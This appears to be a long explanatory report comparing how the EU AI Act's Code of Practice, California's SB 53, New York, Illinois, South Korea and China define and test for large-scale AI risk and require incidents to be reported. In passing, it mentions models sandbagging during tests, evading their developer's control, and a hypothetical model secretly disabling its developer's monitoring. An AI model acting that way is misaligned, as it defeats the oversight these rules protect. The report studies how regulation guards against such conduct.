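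- Testers must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the attackers in the scenario. If the gang would connect the model to hacking tools, the testers have to do so too.
- They need access to the version with the fewest protections, and enough time. At least 20 working days is appropriate for most risks.
- They must minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it could during a test.
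- Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that the developer has already found safe, or the developer has searched for suitable testers and found none.

The developer uses the results to work out how an attack might unfold and to estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number, such as the percentage chance of a certain amount of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". This is lenient compared with the strict rules for testing, because one company may rate a risk "moderate" when another would rate the same risk "critical".

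The developer then compares its findings with risk tiers, the levels of danger it has defined in its Safety and Security Framework, a written policy covering its models. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though the developer can add other measures. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. As an example of an unacceptable tier for cyber offence, the March 2025 draft described a model that can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. The drafters meant this only to show the format and did not endorse the content.

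The comparison must include a safety margin. Suppose a developer sets a hypothetical tier that a model reaches if it can break into 60% of the networks in a simulated test, and its model breaks into 52%. If the testers think a determined attacker could raise that by 10 percentage points, the developer should treat the tier as reached.

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed. It must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add protections such as filtering dangerous requests or admitting only vetted users, and repeat the assessment. If the developer decides the risk is acceptable, it must explain why in its report to the AI Office before release, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. It must keep monitoring the model after release, for example by checking known malware for signs of the model's use.

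### Who decides what is acceptable?

Developers set their own acceptance criteria. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges this but argues that developers cannot loosen the criteria just before a release, because they have to define them in advance.

A signatory can update its Framework if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five working days of confirming it. This makes it harder for a company to loosen its standards unnoticed, but it can still do so openly. The second draft would have required all signatories to use tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale", but the drafters removed this requirement to give companies more flexibility. Two companies could therefore get identical test results for cyber offence and reach opposite decisions about release.

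The criteria are also somewhat circular. A developer must justify how its tiers ensure that risks are acceptable, but the chapter never defines an acceptable risk in terms of deaths, money or probability. A private company therefore decides, at least initially, how much danger the public should accept from its product. Perhaps so many companies and governments could not have agreed on a number.

The developer's decision is not final in law. The chapter's objectives state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could still find that a company's criteria were too lax. CSET makes a stronger claim, describing signing as giving a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act.

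### How the list changed

The experts published three drafts before the final text. The European Commission reports that they received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. The table compares the Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) with the later versions. "Mandatory" means that every signatory had to treat the danger as systemic, and "example" means that it appeared only among further risks to consider.

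| Danger | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory, as a separate item | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
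| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Example | Example |
| Sexual images of children or without consent | Open question | Example | Example | Example |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Not named | Example |

The drafters stopped listing automated AI research separately in the second draft, where they also clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves. This was a sensible correction, because AI research is not itself a harm, though a model that can do it might speed up the arrival of something dangerous.

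Removing discrimination from the mandatory list was much more controversial. In the European Commission's third draft, the experts explained that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the dropped risks serious but thought other laws would deal with them better. They mentioned the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

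The duty to consider the other examples also changed. Under the first draft, signatories "may" identify further risks. The second draft committed them to considering specific ones. The third described these as risks "for potential consideration", but signatories still had to select any that were reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities. The final text requires a structured search that draws on the examples. Discrimination never returned to the mandatory list, but signatories have a clearer duty to consider it than under the third draft.

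### Does the list favour speculative dangers?

Yacine Jernite, of the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the first draft in the company's *EU AI Act* (2024). Judging by the evidence in December 2024, he argued that the draft's list neglected likely risks in favour of a narrow set that included remote ones. He considered help with biological and other such weapons still a remote concern, and loss of control a speculative notion without a clear definition. He thought manipulation depended too much on context for anyone to measure it in a model alone.

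Jernite was most worried about unintended harm from companies putting immature AI into important services. One of his examples was a global computer outage like the one the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024, but triggered by faulty AI-written code. Another was a model that summarises people's case histories so that officials can decide on their benefits. He also suspected that the drafters had chosen dangers that large developers were already willing to discuss, which would disadvantage smaller companies and outside researchers.

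The European Commission's second draft lends some support to that suspicion. Its criteria for choosing risks included whether existing work, by developers or others, had shown that aspects of the risk could be assessed. The criterion is reasonable, since a company can only test for what somebody knows how to test, but it favours dangers that large developers have already studied. The drafters removed the criterion from the third draft, by which time the four dangers were in place.

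Civil society groups made a similar objection, with more emphasis on rights. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) complained that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented risks to fundamental rights. After the third draft, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) argued in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that AI models already discriminate, and that newer models still do so, but covertly. They cited a public letter in which the Act's lead negotiators maintained that systemic risk can also result from the large-scale adoption of models. Caroli had helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer.

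Even under the third draft, a developer that foresaw a systemic risk outside the mandatory list had to assess it if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues therefore overstate the point when they describe the risks outside the list as optional. They quote the drafters as saying that "systemic risk tiers" were optional for these risks, but the tiers are a method of deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They are right, however, that the developer had much more room to decide that no such risk existed.

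The drafters defended their choice again in July 2025, in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called the link to the most advanced models' capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition, and urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to those models. The chapter also invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. So the drafters think a developer should assess some dangers before the evidence is complete, and they do not claim that all four dangers are well documented.

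The drafters have a good case under the text of the Act. Ordinary bias in hiring software probably isn't "specific" to the best models, even though Recital 110 mentions discrimination. Even Jernite's comments support the drafters, because he doubted that anyone could connect discrimination to measurable features of a model without considering a particular use.

The drafters' argument about other laws is weaker. Criminal law already covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that doesn't make it unnecessary to test models for them. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus also postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were meant to address problems such as biased hiring software. The drafters could not have known this in March 2025, but for now the delay leaves a larger gap than they assumed.

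The Act covers foreseeable harm as well as actual harm, so a lack of recorded harm is not a good reason to take a danger off the list. Jernite's complaint is more convincing as an argument about how safety teams divide their time. A team that spends a month testing for loss of control has a month less to check whether its model writes code that could bring down a payment system. His outage example also seems to fit the Act's definition better than discrimination does, because companies are more likely to trust the most capable models with critical code, and one kind of error could spread through many products. In the final text, such an outage would probably fall under "major accidents" or risks to infrastructure, which a developer must consider but may decide are not systemic.

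### Who has signed?

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission's April list had 28 names, including these six large developers. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has signed only the safety and security chapter. TechInformed reported that xAI accused the rest of the Code of "overreach".

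Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. According to Euronews (2025), the company objected that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026, and neither were well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies have models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies with no such model and no plans for one may still sign the chapter voluntarily, if they specify which of their models it will cover. The drafters expected the heavier duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

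Companies outside the Code must still comply with the Act, but they have to show it by other means. CSET expects the chapter to indicate how thorough their efforts should be, but it does not bind them to the list of four dangers. The AI Office raised this problem in a note to the second draft, pointing out that "systemic risk" must have the same meaning for all providers and suggesting that parts of the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines. Meta could therefore argue from Article 3(65) that a danger on the list, such as harmful manipulation, is not a systemic risk of its models, and the Commission could argue that one missing from the list, such as discrimination, is.

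## How do laws outside the EU define large-scale AI risk?

California, New York and Illinois define "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes no such figures. South Korea and China use more open wording than the three states. Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by July 2026.

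### California's definition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or release of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two harms:

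- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
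- evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the law's threshold. Summaries of the law tend to leave out injuries. For example, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". A chemical attack that blinded 200 people and killed nobody would meet the threshold in the law but not the one in the summary.

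Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed patient records presumably count as well as wrecked machines. A fall in share prices does not count, so a model could set off a stock market crash that wiped out far more than $1 billion without reaching the threshold. Yet such a crash is close to what economists originally meant by systemic risk.

The numbers in California's definition cover only how severe the harm must be. Legislators set no minimum probability and did not define "foreseeable" or "material". Two developers might each estimate a one-in-10,000 chance per year that their model will help somebody release nerve gas in a crowded station and kill 500 people. The definition doesn't settle whether that risk is material, so one developer could call it material because so many people could die, while the other could call it immaterial because the attack is so unlikely.

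The most important of the California law's three exclusions covers information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, in a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model). This is a version of marginal risk, but with a different baseline from the EU's. If last year's chatbots already explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium and no book or website does, a developer whose new model gives the same explanation can't use the exclusion, because the only other sources are foundation models. The same risk might not be systemic under the reading of the EU Act that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, since weaker models pose it too.

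The other two exclusions cover lawful federal government activity, such as a military operation, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The last exclusion adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

California's list of dangers is also shorter than the one in the EU's Code of Practice. Both include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but California's omits harmful manipulation. It also omits accidents caused by ordinary mistakes. If a model wrote faulty code that shut down payment systems for a week, the damage could exceed $1 billion and still fall outside the definition, because nobody would have committed a cyberattack, murder or theft, and the model would not have evaded anyone's control.

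### Which models and companies California covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, exceeds the EU's threshold but is well below California's.

The $500 million revenue threshold determines how much a developer has to do about catastrophic risks, not which risks count as catastrophic. A company is a "large frontier developer" if it has trained a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including the capability thresholds it uses. The company sets those thresholds itself, as it does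 under the EU's Code. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must publish a shorter report about the model but does not need a framework.

California legislators acknowledged that these limits might leave out dangerous models. They wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed then. The findings appear in the copy of the law held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*California SB 53*, 2025).

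The law's whistleblower rules already cover weaker models, because they apply the definition of catastrophic risk to any foundation model, with no compute threshold for the model itself. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's framework doesn't have to cover that model.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must assess whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The annual review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and its single-incident requirement. The department can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold itself.

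### What the legislature took out

An earlier version of SB 53 set the human threshold at more than 100 people but was otherwise considerably broader. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the dangerous capabilities listed included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The bill also covered damage to "rights in money or property".

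By September the legislature had lowered the number of victims to 50 but narrowed almost everything else. A scheme or course of conduct no longer counted, nor did a cyberattack in which the model merely assisted. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and added the exclusion for public information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the narrowing to opponents' concerns.

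Halving the victim threshold probably adds few cases, even though it makes the final law look stricter, because it matters only for incidents with 51 to 100 victims. Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" could exclude far more cases, because criminals tend to reuse methods that work, and each attack may be too small to count on its own.

### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, used a different term, "critical harm". *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an article by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, summarises this as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. This version applied to developers that spent over $100 million on compute, whereas California set its threshold by revenue.

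Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the law into line with California's. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendments replace safety protocols for critical harm with frameworks for catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains California's definition almost word for word, with the same three kinds of conduct, exclusions, and thresholds for compute and revenue. The law applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

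The Illinois General Assembly followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its definition again matches California's, including the single-incident rule. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an outside audit until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will operate advanced models in those states and nationwide. That seems right, and it means companies don't have to work with several definitions. It also means any gap in California's definition is now a gap in all three laws.

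### Federal law

The federal government had its own definition until January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order, which President Biden issued in October 2023, covered "dual-use foundation models", roughly those that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, for example by making biological weapons much easier to build. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the threshold in Illinois mirrors this one. The order did not set a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

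When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. California's SB 53 allows for the possibility of federal legislation. If a federal law or regulation defines comparable terms, the state's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with those definitions as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

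### South Korea, China and the Seoul commitments

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has no category equivalent to catastrophic risk. Its main category is "high-impact AI", meaning systems that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. This category resembles the EU's high-risk systems more than the EU's rules for advanced models, because it depends on where people use the AI.

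Article 32 of the Korean Act requires operators of systems trained with more compute than a threshold set by presidential decree to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Korean legislators used compute to choose which systems to cover, as American legislators did, but they didn't define the harm or specify how large a risk must be.

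China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance from a national standards committee, not a statute. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) summarises version 3.0, which the committee published on 14 September 2026. This version sorts risks by origin into three classes: roughly, those that arise within the technology (endogenous), those that arise from its use (application) and the wider effects that follow (derivative). A minor fault and a catastrophe could therefore belong to the same class. Version 3.0 also has a separate framework for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little human help.

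The conference's report, whose contributors include Chinese companies and foreign academics, defines "catastrophic and existential risks" as very serious harms that would be "widespread and difficult to reverse" and might endanger humanity's survival. This definition has no numbers either, and it sounds much harder to meet than California's. A bomb that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold, but few people would call it a threat to humanity's survival.

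At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies voluntarily promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be "intolerable" unless the companies reduced them. They did not agree on a common threshold. SB 53 later made part of this practice a legal duty, and the California Legislature mentions in the law's findings that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

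The table compares these texts. The last column concerns whether separate harms could together make a risk large enough.

| Text | Term | Harm threshold | Kinds of danger | Which models | Can small harms be added together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No number; "significant impact on the Union market" | Harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities; presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
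| California, New York and Illinois | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and certain crimes; evading control | Foundation models above 10^26 FLOP | Only within a single incident |
| California's July 2025 bill (never law) | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Similar, but also help with cyberattacks | Foundation models of developers that had trained one above 10^26 FLOP | Yes, within one scheme or course of conduct |
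| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 32 | No special term | None | Open | Systems above a compute threshold set by decree | Nothing in the article prevents it |
| China's framework 3.0 (guidance) | Endogenous, application and derivative risks | The classes do not depend on the size of the harm | Broad | AI generally, with a separate part on agents | The classes do not depend on it |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Dual-use foundation model | No number; "serious risk" | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Highly capable general models; reporting above 10^26 operations | No rule |
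| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Severe, intolerable risk | Each company sets its own | Each company decides | Signatories' frontier models | Each company decides |

### Eleven attacks on hospitals

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to attack a group of hospitals. Three patients die because ambulances have to take them elsewhere, and the damage to equipment and records comes to $300 million. Ten similar attacks follow over the next year, each with the same toll, bringing the total to 33 deaths and $3.3 billion in damage.

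Strictly, catastrophic risk means a material risk of harm that a developer could have foreseen, rather than the harm itself. The table compares the laws now in place with the July 2025 version of SB 53. It treats a material risk of harm like this as foreseeable, and all the damage as property damage.

| What happens | California, New York and Illinois | California's July 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
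| One attack, directed by criminals | No: too small, and humans supervise it | No: too small |
| One attack, carried out by the model alone | No: too small | No: too small |
| Eleven attacks in a year by one gang, which directs each of them | No: humans supervise them | Yes: one course of conduct |
| Eleven attacks in a year for one gang, carried out by the model alone | No: each is a separate incident | Yes: one course of conduct |
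| Eleven attacks in one night, carried out by the model alone | Probably: they look like a single incident | Yes |
| Eleven attacks in a year for unrelated gangs, carried out by the model alone | No: each is a separate incident | Probably not: the gangs share no scheme |

When a model carries out all of one gang's attacks over a year, whether the harm counts depends on the single-incident rule. If the attacks were counted together, the fourth would bring the damage above $1 billion. Because each is counted separately, the gang could continue for years without any attack being large enough to count. The same harm would probably count if the model hit all the hospitals in one night through the same flaw in their software.

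The deaths would total only 33 if they were added together, which is still below the threshold. If each attack also seriously injured two people, the total would be 55, and the outcome on that measure would also depend on the rule.

None of the three states defines "incident", so a court would have to decide whether attacks on three successive nights were one incident or three. The timing of the attacks could therefore determine whether the law treats $3.3 billion of damage as catastrophic.

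The requirement about human supervision may matter even more. SB 53 covers expert-level help with weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Because the overseer doesn't need to have good intentions, an attack that killed 500 patients would fall outside the definition if a criminal approved each step, unless the model had also evaded somebody's control. The July wording would have covered that attack because the model assisted in it.

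Some cases in between are harder to classify. A criminal might choose a hospital to attack, start the model and then leave it unsupervised. Choosing the target is arguably intervention, but the model carries out the attack alone. As models become more capable of working alone, such cases will probably become more common, and more attacks will meet the condition.

Under the EU Act, the supervision doesn't matter and the risk isn't limited to one incident. If the attacks threatened European hospitals, the Commission could consider all eleven together. It would still have to show that the risk was specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If an older model could have helped the gang just as much, the developer would have a reasonable defence.

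In South Korea, an operator covered by Article 32 would have to assess the risk regardless of whether three people or 300 might die. China's framework would presumably classify the attacks as an application risk, but that classification does not indicate whether they should be treated as a catastrophe.

### Are numbers better than open wording?

Numerical thresholds make the severity of harm easier to argue about. They prevent a developer from claiming that 60 deaths are not "significant" and a regulator from treating a minor outage as a catastrophe. They also help whistleblowers, because an employee who is unsure whether the law protects a report can at least ask whether the danger might hurt more than 50 people.

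But a clear severity threshold is of limited use when nobody can predict severity accurately. Developers have to assess catastrophic risks before an attack, when the number of victims is much harder to determine than it is afterwards. A safety team might estimate that an attack would kill between 10 and 200 people. The threshold lies inside that range, so the team still has to use its judgement.

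The rest of the definition can also remain vague. New York's original bill already contained numbers for deaths and damage. Hochul still complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The case for open wording is stronger when harm is slow or spread out. The World Internet Conference describes the effects of AI on work, education and independent judgement as accumulating over time "rather than appearing in a single incident". It cites Bank of Korea research that found employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of the lost jobs in industries highly exposed to AI.

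California's definition could not cover such losses at any threshold, because they involve no deaths, property damage or incident. The EU definition could arguably cover them because it refers to society as a whole.

Still, including a harm in a legal definition doesn't make the harm measurable. The Bank of Korea's researchers could not separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes in how companies hire. A developer told to assess its own model's share of those 268,000 jobs would have little evidence on which to base an estimate, and if the estimate were badly wrong, a regulator would have trouble proving it.

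There is also a good reason not to add up every small harm. If a popular model, without meaningful human supervision, committed 150,000 unrelated frauds in a year, worth an average of $10,000 each, the total would be $1.5 billion. If such frauds were counted together, any sufficiently popular model might pose a "catastrophic" risk through everyday crime, and the term would no longer be limited to disasters. The frauds would still be a serious problem, but police and banks might be better placed to deal with them than a team testing for biological weapons.

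The World Internet Conference matches the response to the kind of harm instead of setting a single threshold. It recommends long-term monitoring for harms that build up gradually, and testing before release for those that could be widespread and irreversible. It judges urgency and consequences qualitatively. This seems a sensible way to set priorities, but it would be hard to enforce against a company that judged its own risks to be modest.

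A numerical threshold therefore seems worth keeping for sudden disasters, but slow harms probably need separate rules. The single-incident rule is harder to defend for one gang's series of attacks, because they have a common cause and their total damage can be calculated. California legislators could cover such a series by restoring "scheme, or course of conduct", which would still exclude the 150,000 unrelated frauds. They would also need to restore "assist in a cyberattack" to cover a gang that directs the model itself. Neither change would cover eleven unrelated gangs using the same model, even if its developer could have stopped them all with one fix.

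## Which incidents must be reported, and what do the records miss?

The EU and California require AI developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, mostly those that have already harmed someone. The authorities don't have to publish these reports, so the public learns about AI incidents mainly from databases compiled from news stories. These databases capture only a fraction of the harm.

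### Serious incidents in the EU

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

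One death is enough to meet the EU definition, so its threshold is far lower than those in California's definition of catastrophic risk. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU definition leaves out near misses.

Parts of it are also hard to apply. A four-day power cut is serious, but the power comes back, so a company could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a developer can't use the clause on fundamental rights until somebody has listed all the relevant duties, decided what breaches each one, and worked out what a breach would look like in the developer's own data.

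Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The definition of a serious incident concerns AI systems, but this duty falls on the companies that make the models. Suppose a start-up builds a medical advice app on another company's model, and the app tells a man with chest pains to take an antacid, and he dies. The malfunction occurred in the start-up's system, and his family and doctors know about the death. The model's developer may have only a conversation about indigestion, stored among millions of others, and no record that the man died.

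Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, deal with this mismatch by asking whether the involvement of a company's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion is enough. The company must then send an initial report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, within a fixed time:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
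|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because the authorities can still contain an attack.

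Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, has similar limits of 2, 10 and 15 days, but the five-day limit appears only in the Code. It applies to theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Thieves can copy the weights without hurting anybody, and Article 3(49) doesn't mention such thefts. Since the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, a company could argue that a harmless theft is not a serious incident, though that would defeat the apparent purpose of the five-day limit.

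The deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, so they never start for a company that doesn't find out. To limit this problem, Samwald and colleagues require signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users and the businesses that build on their models how to report an incident.

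While an incident remains unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of the incident being resolved. The company may cover several similar incidents in the report on the first one, so there can be fewer reports than incidents.

### California's critical safety incidents

California uses a different term and a narrower list. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

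- unauthorised access to, changes to, or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

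The last item excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A frontier developer must report any of these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York's amended law uses the same definition.

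An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an amendment limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The committee doesn't name the categories, but they are presumably theft of weights and loss of control, because both now count only if they cause death or bodily injury.

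This amendment matters most for stolen models. If thieves copy a frontier model and nobody has been hurt yet, the developer doesn't have to tell the state, although a warning would be most useful then. Gomez and colleagues say that a developer can see the theft but usually can't see what the thieves do afterwards, because any harm happens outside its systems. The developer may therefore never learn that the incident has become reportable.

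SB 53's reporting duty covers the theft of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a thief could use a stolen model to destroy a company's records without making the theft reportable. Descriptions of this duty that include property damage are slightly too broad, because that wording comes from the law's whistleblower rules.

A model deceiving its developer is the only category of reportable incident that requires no harm. This category is still narrow, and the developer is the first to judge whether the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

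The table compares how the two sets of rules would treat five invented events.

| Event | EU, under the Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| A man dies after following a chatbot's medical advice | Report within 10 days | Probably not reportable |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody has been hurt | Report within 5 days, though the Act's definition leaves room for dispute | Not reportable |
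| A model secretly switches off its developer's monitoring during normal use, and no harm follows | Probably a near miss, with no deadline | Report within 15 days if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Criminals direct a model in an attack that permanently disables a power station, and nobody is hurt | Report within 2 days | Probably not reportable, because humans supervise the attack |
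| A developer blocks a cyberattack before it does any damage | Near miss, with no deadline | Not reportable, unless the model also deceived the developer |

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators had earlier proposed a maximum of $10 million. A developer is large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so the penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

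### Who gets to see the reports?

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists can't use that law to obtain them. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised and combined information. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. An earlier version of the bill would have directed the state's Attorney General to publish such a summary, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

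In the EU, reports about models go to the AI Office and reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets or share them with the public. It is unclear how many reports either the AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services has received.

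There are good reasons for some secrecy. A report may describe a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed yet, and companies will probably write more frankly if they don't expect their reports to become public. But if the first Californian summary gives only an anonymised total, such as three incidents, without explaining what went wrong, other developers will learn hardly anything about how to avoid the same failures.

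### How the public databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system is implicated in what its editors call "an alleged harm or near harm event". It contained 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. Contributors send in material, mostly news articles, and human editors group it into incidents. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions and find that 123 named people made 4,932 of them (84%). Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across rather than searching systematically.

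The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects groups of articles about the same event from a news platform, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. By mid-2026 it had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

The OECD's incident monitor counts about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but it may not cover six times as many events. It processes articles in a four-day window, so a story that newspapers return to a month later can appear as a second incident. It also picks up general articles about a trend.

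A third collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, sorts incidents by kind of risk and by cause, including whether a human or an AI caused the harm and whether the harm was intentional.

None of this gives a reliable count of severe incidents. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, including one for types of harm, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. Its total therefore combines incidents of very different severity, from deaths to embarrassing chatbot answers.

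Even a complete classification of incidents would depend heavily on the severity scale. Gomez and colleagues rated ten incidents, some of them clusters of related events, from 1 to 5. In one, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 per hour. Regulators treated this as severe, but it didn't reach level 4 in any single category of harm because the scale had no suitable category for humiliation or distress. Gomez and colleagues list one AI Incident Database entry for the whole episode, so counting entries wouldn't show its size either.

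### How a harmful event can disappear

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to write malware that disrupts the treatment of a town's drinking water, and thirty people become seriously ill. The incident has to pass through five stages before the public can read about it in an official record as an AI incident.

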